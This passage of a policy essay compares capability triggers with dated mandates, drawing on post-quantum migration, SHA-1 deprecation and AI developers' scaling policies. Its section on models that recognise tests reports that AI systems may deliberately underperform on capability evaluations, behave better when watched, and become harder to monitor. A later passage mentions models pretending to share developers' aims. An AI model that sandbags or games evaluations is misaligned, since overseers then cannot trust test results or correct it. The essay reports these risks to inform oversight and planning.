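The people making these leaps have begun to publish less. Google's team released its earlier attack circuits in full but withheld the 2026 one because a detailed blueprint could help an attacker. It also thought that saying nothing would leave defenders overestimating their safety margin, so it published the circuit's size with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify the claim without seeing the circuit.

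The proof concerns the step of the attack that takes the most computation, adding two points on an elliptic curve. Google first published a digital fingerprint of its secret circuit, so that it could not swap in a different one later. A program then used the circuit to generate 9,000 random test inputs, which kept Google from choosing easy ones, and checked the circuit's answers. A circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would have had practically no chance of passing. Anyone can verify, without seeing the circuit, that the program ran correctly and that the circuit was no larger than stated.

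The proof makes the circuit's size hard to dispute, but the estimate of half a million physical qubits still depends on hardware assumptions that the proof does not cover. More importantly, outsiders know about the circuit only because Google chose to tell them. In late 2025, Aaronson warned that researchers would at some point stop publishing such estimates. Cloudflare quotes his warning and believes that point has now passed. It also notes that Oratomic deliberately left out crucial details.

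Google's researchers think that if a state keeps its quantum computer secret, the first sign of it might be theft on a blockchain, where some old Bitcoin wallets have left their public keys exposed for years. But an intelligence service might leave the coins alone and quietly read recorded traffic. Cloudflare reports that Sophie Schmieg has compared this with the breaking of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

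Secrecy can make a trigger unreliable even for a short upgrade. In the earlier comparison of plans, warnings lasted three years on average, and about 15% were too short for a six-month upgrade. If secrecy hides the signal for the first two years, that share rises to 57%. A two-year delay is consistent with the answers on secret research in Mosca and Piani's survey.

Expert opinion can partly make up for missing publications, because specialists hear things before they appear in print. According to *How Many Years of Shelf Life Does Your Password Still Have?*, Aaronson wrote in April 2026 that hardware and error-correction researchers he trusted were telling him a code-breaking machine ought to be possible by around 2029. Planners should take that seriously, but a rule based on expert opinion would have to specify which experts count and what they must say.

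### What AI capability tests measure

An AI developer can test the model it is worried about, which gives it an advantage over anyone trying to guess how advanced a foreign quantum laboratory is. But the test results are hard to interpret.

METR's time horizon is a widely used measure of general progress. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

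In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Growth has sped up since *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, in which ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

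The measure works best where a computer can check the answer. METR also tried tasks that require judgement, and models did worse. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many dangerous skills, such as coaching a novice in a laboratory, are more like these judgement tasks than like coding.

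Equal multiples of the horizon do not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

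Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the original horizon estimates relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of these tasks, they cannot show how much better it is than the last one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of doubling, the top of that range is 13 months of progress ahead of the bottom. A planner with a 24-hour threshold could not have known whether the model had crossed it.

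The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Triggers normally depend on the horizon itself, the less reliable figure. The trend is better suited to deciding how often to test.

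### Why the answer is so often "cannot rule it out"

Karnofsky's limit eval is the hardest practical test of whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Once a model passes it, the developer can no longer rule out that the model could help, and no acceptable experiment can confirm that it could.

A trigger that required proof would therefore never go off. If the trigger is instead that the developer can no longer rule out the skill, it will go off earlier, but with some false alarms. It is also easier to dispute, because people can disagree about how much evidence it takes to rule something out.

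Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how such an argument can develop. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model meets the threshold if capabilities progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a stock-market filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of the company, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

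Readers cannot easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR was able to share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. This is more than outsiders would learn about a secret quantum programme, but a regulator relying on the public version would still have to accept much of it without seeing the evidence.

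### How far a model moves between tests

Suppose a developer tests its best model every six months. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, then over that interval it grows by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

At the historical doubling time of 210 days, the factor would have been only 1.8. A test schedule that left a reasonable margin a few years ago may now be too slow.

Suppose that safeguards must be in place before any model reaches a 100-hour horizon. A model could score just below the alarm level in January and be 3.2 times better in July, so the alarm must go off at about 32 hours even if the safeguards are ready to switch on. If they take another six months to build, the model has a full year to improve tenfold, and the alarm level falls to about 10 hours. The best public models are at 27 hours, so a company could still wait if its safeguards were ready, but would already be late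 if it had yet to build them.

Testing more often, about every two months, would keep the gain between tests to a factor of 1.5 if the current trend held. But capability rises in steps as new models are released, and a step can be larger than the trend suggests. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was 2.4 times as long, while the current trend would imply about 1.6 times. A testing schedule therefore needs a rule that the developer also test any model much more capable than the last.

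Testing just before release may be too late. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. By the time a developer tests a finished model for release, its staff may have used the model for weeks, and someone could have stolen it.

### Models that recognise tests

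An AI model that recognises a test might change its behaviour, which a quantum computer cannot do, so a reassuring result may not show how the model would behave in use. The model might deliberately do badly on a capability test or behave better than usual on a test of its conduct.

AISI reported in December 2026 that models recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more broadly that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitoring often means having one model read another's actions and written reasoning, so it becomes less useful if the reasoning reveals less. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected.

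Nobody has published a good estimate of how much this distorts the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic disclosed about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a planner cannot adjust the threshold to correct for the distortion, and should give less weight to a clean result than to an alarming one.

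### Seven questions to ask about a signal

A closed model passing a demanding hacking test is one signal that avoids some of these problems, because it does not depend on a developer's judgement of its own model. Defenders can then expect an open model with the same skill within months, since AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Companies keep the weights of closed models private and can block dangerous requests, but anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

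The table applies the same questions to that signal and to a public break of a 32-bit elliptic-curve key.

| Question | A quantum computer publicly breaks a 32-bit key | A closed AI model passes a demanding hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| What does it warn of? | A machine that can break 256-bit keys | An open model with the same skill and no reliable safeguards |
| Who would see it? | Everyone, if the team publishes | Testers with access to the model, and everyone else if they publish |
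| Could the threat arrive without it? | Yes, if a team skips the demonstration or keeps it secret | Yes, if an open model gets there first or somebody steals the closed one |
| How short could the warning be? | Possibly nothing | About four months on AISI's figures, less if the tester delays publication |
| Could anyone fake or dispute it? | Tricks are possible, so an outsider should choose the key | Automatic scoring limits disputes, but weak prompting could hide the skill |
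| Could it go out of date? | Yes, because better algorithms shorten the step to 256 bits | Yes, since the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 |
| What work could it safely start? | None that must finish before a CRQC arrives | Jobs that take well under four months |

A break of a 32-bit key would still be a good reason to switch off any remaining old encryption, but it should not be the trigger for starting a migration. A hospital could use the hacking test to decide when to rush out software patches or disconnect exposed equipment. But if it needs a year to replace the machines it cannot patch, it has to begin before any closed model passes the test.

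## Keeping the commitment when it falls due

A plan with a sensible date or a reliable signal can still fail when it falls due, because some of the people it binds will not be ready. They usually respond to a fixed date by asking for a later one, but a capability trigger also lets them argue that the condition has not been met, or rewrite it.

### How the web gave up SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. Signature systems sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so they are safe only while nobody can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. An attacker who could produce one might ask a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities, to sign a harmless certificate, and then copy the signature to a forged one.

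Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still more computing than anyone was likely to pay for, but NIST took it as a warning. In 2006 it told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and no later than the end of 2010. In January 2011 NIST extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

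In February 2014, after the extra three years had passed, the web survey company Netcraft found that well over 90% of website certificates still used SHA-1. NIST's own website used a SHA-1 certificate issued three weeks after NIST's ban took effect.

Browser makers could penalise websites in a way that NIST could not, because a website loses visitors if their browsers warn them away. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that certificate authorities must stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by January 2016 and that Windows would reject them from January 2017. In September 2014 Google said that Chrome would soon start marking sites as less secure if their SHA-1 certificates ran into 2017. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adopted similar dates, and the industry body that sets certificate rules also adopted the January 2016 cut-off.

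As the cut-off approached, the certificate authority Symantec proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year to customers who were not ready. In October 2015, before the members had voted, Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin published a collision in SHA-1's inner function, which they had found in ten days on 64 graphics processors. This was not a collision in SHA-1 itself, but they estimated a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, a price that had earlier been forecast to be several years away. They urged the members to reject the extension, and Symantec withdrew it.

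The January 2016 cut-off then held, with a few exceptions. Mozilla let Symantec issue a handful of new SHA-1 certificates to the payment processor Worldpay, which had thousands of terminals that could not accept anything newer. The browser makers considered rejecting all SHA-1 certificates by mid-2016, six months early, but did not. Chrome stopped accepting them in January 2017, while Microsoft missed its own date and waited until May.

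Most of the web had stopped using SHA-1 certificates before anyone published a full SHA-1 collision. Mozilla measured the share of Firefox's encrypted connections that relied on them at 3.5% in May 2016 and 0.8% that October. On 23 February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first full collision, two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The collision prompted Mozilla to finish switching off SHA-1 the next day.

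So the deadlines influenced website owners more than the attacks did, provided that somebody could punish the owners for being late. The attacks mostly influenced the few organisations that set the deadlines. The attack by Wang and her colleagues gave NIST a reason to choose a deadline, and the one by Stevens and his colleagues gave the certificate industry a reason to keep one.

Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code, also relied on SHA-1 but had no deadline for replacing it. Its developers added a check for the known kind of collision within months of the 2017 result, but did not release support for a different hash function until 2020. The comparison with the web is imperfect because Git was less exposed. NIST has given the remaining uses of SHA-1 until the end of 2030, 25 years after the first serious attack.

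### A two-year postponement for payment cards

In the same period, the payment-card industry postponed a deadline partly because of SHA-1. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, sets security rules for businesses that handle card payments. In April 2015, after researchers broke an older protocol for encrypting web connections, the council told businesses to stop relying on that protocol and its successor, TLS 1.0, by 30 June 2016. In December 2015 it postponed the deadline to 30 June 2018.

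The council's general manager, Stephen Orfei, said that the change was technically simple but caused business problems, especially for merchants with many customers on older phones. The same merchants were also replacing SHA-1 certificates and, in the United States, introducing chip cards. A lead-time estimate based only on the technical work would have missed these problems. Organisations moving to PQC will have the same difficulty if they must also urgently patch flaws found by AI.

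The council attached conditions to the two-year extension. New systems still could not depend on the old protocols, service providers still had to offer a newer one by June 2016, and every business that needed the extra time had to have a written migration plan. The council also exempted payment terminals that their owners could show were not vulnerable to the known attacks. The conditions kept the work going, and the council did not move the date again.

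Postponements are more dangerous when the threat could arrive during the extra time. If the chance of a CRQC arriving is 5% each year from the end of 2026, an organisation that finishes migrating at the end of 2030 has about a 19% chance of being too late. A three-year delay, which is what NIST allowed for SHA-1, raises that to 30%.

### How Britain's dates were received

None of the NCSC's dates for PQC has come due yet, but DSIT's *Perspectives on the plan for PQC transition* (2025) examines whether organisations in Britain's critical infrastructure are taking them seriously. Cambridge Consultants and Capgemini carried out the study for DSIT, the UK's science department, which published it in November 2025, eight months after the NCSC's timeline. It covers the views of regulators and companies in energy, finance, healthcare, telecommunications and transport.

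The department introduced the study by saying that the NCSC had set out activities that organisations "must carry out to migrate safely". The wording is reasonable as advice, but a hurried reader could mistake "must" for a legal duty, which the NCSC's guidance does not create. The regulators' opinions therefore matter at least as much as the companies'. An energy or telecoms regulator could write the 2031 milestone into its own rules and attach a sanction to missing it, as the browser makers attached one to the SHA-1 dates.

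Even a favourable reception would be weak evidence that operators will finish on time. Few people in the certificate business disputed that SHA-1 had to be replaced, but most websites were still using it three years after NIST's original deadline.

### Acting without certainty in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. The company groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, but a model that reached the threshold needed ASL-3.

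Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on some of the substitute tests for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not tell whether these results put the model over the threshold, and was still testing it when it was released.

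Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) dealt with this uncertainty by requiring the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, according to Crouse (2025) in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested at the same time, had improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold.

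The new safeguards included filters that screen conversations for biological weapons content and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are a large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

This is the best example so far of a capability trigger working as intended. It helped that Anthropic had decided, after testing the previous model, to have the stronger safeguards ready for the next one whether or not they proved necessary. It also helped that Anthropic expected the safeguards' conversation filters to add only moderately to its computing costs, and that it could release the model on schedule.

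But the company had also changed the standard eight days earlier. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. That is plausible, but Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, has since written that some people at the company had understood ASL-3 to require protection against such employees, and that he thought this goal unrealistic in the time available. In May 2025, an outsider could not have told whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or weakening the standard so that it could meet it.

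More testing did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed the safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial but still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results come in.

### What the 2026 rewrite removed

Version 2.2 set out increasingly severe responses to inadequate safeguards. Anthropic could first use a temporary measure that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject. If that was not possible, it had to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

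These rules applied to ASL-3. The policy specified much less for ASL-4, which Anthropic expected to need for models that could help a state's weapons programme. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, it did require security that would at least protect the weights from theft by states.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version moved the hardest requirements into Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and kept firm promises to delay only for the two competitive situations described earlier. The company must instead publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. These reports cover some models used only internally, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine a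 report if it covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. US politics had shifted towards competition and growth, and away from safety rules. One company might also be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the highest level of security, meant to withstand the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

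The ambiguity had come up again on 10 February, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold at which a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the threshold, along with the duty to show that the company had reduced the risks from such a model to an acceptable level.

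### The argument over the rewrite

Critics object mainly to the loss of the promise to pause. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue that the promise discouraged releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have attracted public attention and perhaps regulators. They argue that a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead will not cause the same reaction. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments" on model releases, since Anthropic itself decides whether the safety argument it promises is good.

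The old promise was weaker than many people thought. According to GovAI, even the first version, in 2023, had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards passed a threshold or was about to.

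Even so, the rewrite changed what happens when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, it had to keep strong safeguards unless it could show that a rival lacked them. Now it adopts the strongest ones only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Companies disclose little about their security or unreleased models, so evidence of either kind will often be missing, and the weaker set of promises will then apply by default.

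Karnofsky led the rewrite and defends it. He says he never meant these policies to make one careful company stop while others carried on, and regrets that the first version gave that impression. He had seen the promise create enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that models were below the higher thresholds, because everyone knew that declaring a model over one of them could force a damaging pause with little public benefit. Karnofsky does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he did not want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

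This is a serious problem for any trigger that a company applies to itself, and it gets worse as the required action becomes more burdensome. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections, which used a moderate amount of computing power, while it was still unsure whether they were required, but it changed the rule when the next step might have set back development by years.

Karnofsky also argues that rigid promises can misdirect effort. He suspects that the focus on preventing theft of the weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected Anthropic against more kinds of attack. He does not believe that any leading AI company would pause for long, on its own, because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old promise offered the public little protection, and it is better to know that now. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, but it came to a similar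 view.

Karnofsky's defence makes a stronger case against the old policy than for the new one. An unreliable promise can still be useful, because the company must explain itself when it breaks the promise. Karnofsky expects embarrassment over missed goals to have some of the same effect, though he says he cannot be confident of it.

### Dated goals where conditional duties stood

The new roadmap consists largely of goals with target dates, so Anthropic has partly replaced capability triggers with a calendar. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the ones that it has finished, changed or dropped:

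| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Started by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; Anthropic set no further goal |
| List the parts and costs of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Achieved by 8 July |
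| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved |
| Check systematically that training fits the company's published principles for Claude | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly achieved |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways around the weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic judged the outcomes itself, but its record is better than NIST's with SHA-1. The evidence is clearest for the last goal. Anthropic compared its automated system with the outside testers it pays to report weaknesses, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the testers had weeks or months.

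The two goals that Anthropic moved or retired also show how easily it can change a date. Ten days before the secure research environment was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to put the staff on broader security work. That may well have been a better use of their time. It retired the goal on Claude's principles 18 days after the target date. By then it had stopped routinely running one of the promised checks, because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. Anthropic recorded all of this publicly, so outsiders learned more about these changes than about its discussions of the old thresholds.

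Anthropic describes the roadmap as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. Nothing has to stop if a goal is late, so the roadmap is not a calendar mandate. In this respect, the goals are more like the NCSC's milestones than the browser makers' cut-off for SHA-1.

Some of the dates may also be too late. On its roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". Its largest security goal, a set of improvements meant to make its systems much harder to break into, is due on 1 July 2027. Under the old policy, Anthropic should have had security against states in place before training such a model. Under the new one, Anthropic could have the model six months before it finishes more modest improvements, without breaking any promise. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced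 in November 2026 may reduce the gap, but the roadmap did not require it.

Anthropic has meanwhile kept revising the threshold itself. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. An April revision clarified that this meant faster progress overall, not more productive researchers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays constant or falls because something else is slowing it down.

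Suppose that AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it. Progress continues at the old rate, so the model is below the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration, which is not happening here. But if the chip shortage ends, the pace doubles at once, and the trigger will have given the developer no warning. The revised wording may describe the danger more accurately but be less useful as a warning.

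Not every revision made a threshold harder to reach. When Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons in May, it lowered the required harm from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse. But the model must now be able to replace a scarce specialist, whereas significant help to a team was enough before, so it is hard to say whether the new threshold is higher or lower overall. By contrast, anyone could see that NIST had moved its SHA-1 deadline by three years.

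### Promises nobody made at the time

One response to shifting thresholds, proposed on the forum LessWrong, is the "retroactive if-then commitment". Developers would ask what they would have promised several years ago, before they had money at stake in a particular model, and keep that promise now. For example, a careful person writing in 2020 might have said that development should pause if a model pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done things that look like this, so on this view companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what to do.

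The proposal is right about how thresholds drift. A result that would have alarmed people in 2020 can seem ordinary by 2026 because they got used to it in small steps. But nobody wrote the promise in 2020, so someone has to invent it now, knowing what models can do. A person who wants a pause will imagine a stricter promise than a company that doesn't.

Anthropic's old policies are a fairer test because they are real texts. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this level of ability did not require ASL-3 safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. A retroactive rule would have held the company to its first judgement. The extra safeguards would have been unnecessary if the second judgement was right, but valuable if the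 company had just grown used to the risk.

The 2025 version would have more drastic effects. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for speeding up AI research. GovAI notes that Anthropic had earlier used this threshold as its working definition of the old one, which required protection against states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of protection within about two years without pausing development or doing something nearly as costly. Enforcing the 2025 version would therefore probably mean a long pause. Supporters of the proposal would welcome this, but it would also renew the pressure to find that no model had met the threshold.

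A more workable rule would be to judge each model by the policy in force when its training began. A company could still correct a bad threshold, but only for models it had not yet started training. Nobody would have to guess what a cautious person would have written in 2020, and a company could not loosen a rule to let a nearly finished model pass.

### Two restrictions that no threshold required

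In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much it had improved at finding them.

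No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this. Version 3.0 had four thresholds, for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, and no revision up to July 2026 added one for hacking. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as a capability to watch and suggested phased releases or different levels of access for models that were good at them. Anthropic dropped that passage in February, then in April did roughly what it had suggested. GovAI had guessed that the company removed hacking because it no longer thought the risk was likely to be catastrophic.

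The episode supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a binding rule. It also exposes a weakness that triggers have even when a company acts in good faith. The company must choose the dangerous capabilities in advance, and Anthropic's list did not include the first capability that justified withholding a model from the public.

The other restriction came from the US government. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies would show the government their top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly created no licence requirement. Nevertheless, on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

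The government had not published a capability threshold that would have required the withdrawal, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about its testing arrangements. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. Officials acted on what they believed the models could do, as they would under a capability trigger, but no company could have checked in advance whether its next model would prompt officials to act.

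### Who can hold whom to it

The cases differ in who could enforce the commitment, whether outsiders could see a breach, and what it took to back down:

| Commitment | Who could enforce it | How visible a breach was | How to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers' dates for SHA-1 | Browser makers, against any website | Anyone could inspect a certificate | A public proposal to the industry, or an exception for a named company |
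| Card industry's date for TLS 1.0 | Card companies and banks, against merchants | An inspector could scan a merchant's systems | The council announced a new date |
| NCSC's dates for PQC | Nobody, unless a regulator adopts them | Partly visible from outside | An organisation can simply be late |
| Anthropic's thresholds before 2026 | Anthropic's own leaders | Mostly hidden in test results | Judge the model to be below the threshold, or rewrite the policy |
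| Anthropic's roadmap since 2026 | Anthropic's own leaders | Dates and changes are public | Post an update |
| US action of June 2026 | The government, against the developer | The withdrawal was public, but not the standard | Officials lift the order |

Dates are easier to check than capability triggers, but not necessarily easier to enforce. NIST set a clear deadline for SHA-1 and missed it on its own website. The browser makers succeeded because people reached websites through their browsers, and because they were enforcing the deadline mainly against others. Microsoft missed its own date for Windows by four months.

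AI developers mostly enforce their own thresholds, though legislation has begun to change this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons. However, Anthropic meets its duties under such laws through a separate compliance document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so SB 53 does not clearly oblige Anthropic to keep a promise that appears only in that policy.

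The penalty is also small compared with the cost of the largest commitments. A company that would lose $1 billion by delaying a model would not delay it to avoid a $1 million fine, though it might to avoid the publicity or a lawsuit. An order to withdraw the model, like the one in June, is a much stronger sanction, but it gives developers little reason to prepare unless they know beforehand what would trigger it. The certificate authorities had more than two years' notice of the January 2016 cut-off, while Anthropic had to withdraw its models three days after a launch.

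## Revising the plan when the evidence moves: the post-quantum dates in 2026

The SHA-1 and payment-card deadlines came under pressure to move later. In 2026, new attacks and warnings led companies and officials to move some post-quantum dates earlier. The year is therefore a good test of whether a mandate with fixed dates can respond to evidence, which is supposed to be the main advantage of a capability trigger.

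### Spring: Google and Cloudflare choose 2029

At the end of March, Google and Oratomic published much lower estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Around the same time, Google set 2029 as the target for completing its move to PQC, and Cloudflare adopted the same year in April. Google cited progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates of what an attack requires. Cloudflare also cited the way such advances compound and the growing secrecy around them.

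Both companies gave themselves less than four years. That is more realistic for them than for most organisations, because they control much of what has to change. Google makes a browser and runs many of the servers it connects to, so it can upgrade both ends of a connection. A hospital has to wait for manufacturers to update its scanners.

The curves that Shaw fitted to the expert survey put the chance that a CRQC arrives before migration is finished at 3% to 11% if migration finishes at the end of 2029, and at 24% to 44% if it finishes at the end of 2035. These figures may be too low, since the experts answered before the March papers came out. But none of the four official schedules changed that spring.

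### June: firm dates for the most important systems

Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June, gave civilian agencies their first firm finishing dates. (The White House first posted it as Executive Order 14409.) Agencies must use PQC for key establishment by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031, but only in two groups of systems:

- High-impact systems, for which the government rates the possible damage as "high" if someone reads the data, alters it or makes the system unavailable. One "high" rating out of the three is enough.
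- High-value assets, a label that agencies give to especially important information and systems under a separate OMB procedure.

National security systems remain on a separate schedule. The White House also made the new dates subject to funding and gave outsiders no right to enforce them in court, as it did in NSM-10.

The order also sets deadlines for the people who will do the work. Each agency had 30 days to name an official to lead its migration. NIST must begin a pilot migration on some of its own systems by 19 December 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027. That leaves agencies three years to use what NIST learns before the first big deadline.

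The order directs the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose two rules for contractors. The first, also due by 19 December, would require covered contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The second, due in March 2027, would require contractors to accept reports of cryptographic weaknesses in their systems. Neither rule binds anyone until the council makes it final. The order gives contractors a single date, without the extra year that agencies have for signatures, so the council will have to decide whether contractors must switch to post-quantum signatures before the agencies they supply.

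Two days after the order, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued instructions for carrying it out in memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). Agencies had until 22 October to submit a plan. They are to spend 2026 and 2027 mostly on inventories and planning, run pilots and early migrations in 2027 and 2028, then move their priority systems.

Vought expanded the priority group beyond what the order required, adding systems with highly sensitive data and any others that an agency considers particularly vulnerable to a quantum computer. This matters because a system may hold records that must stay secret until 2060 but not be important enough to count as high-impact, and the order alone would have set no date for it.

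Agencies should finish migrating their remaining systems by 2035, but even that date depends on their assessment of the risk and on whether suitable products are for sale.

| US systems | Key establishment | Signatures | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian high-value assets and high-impact systems | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | Executive Order 14412 |
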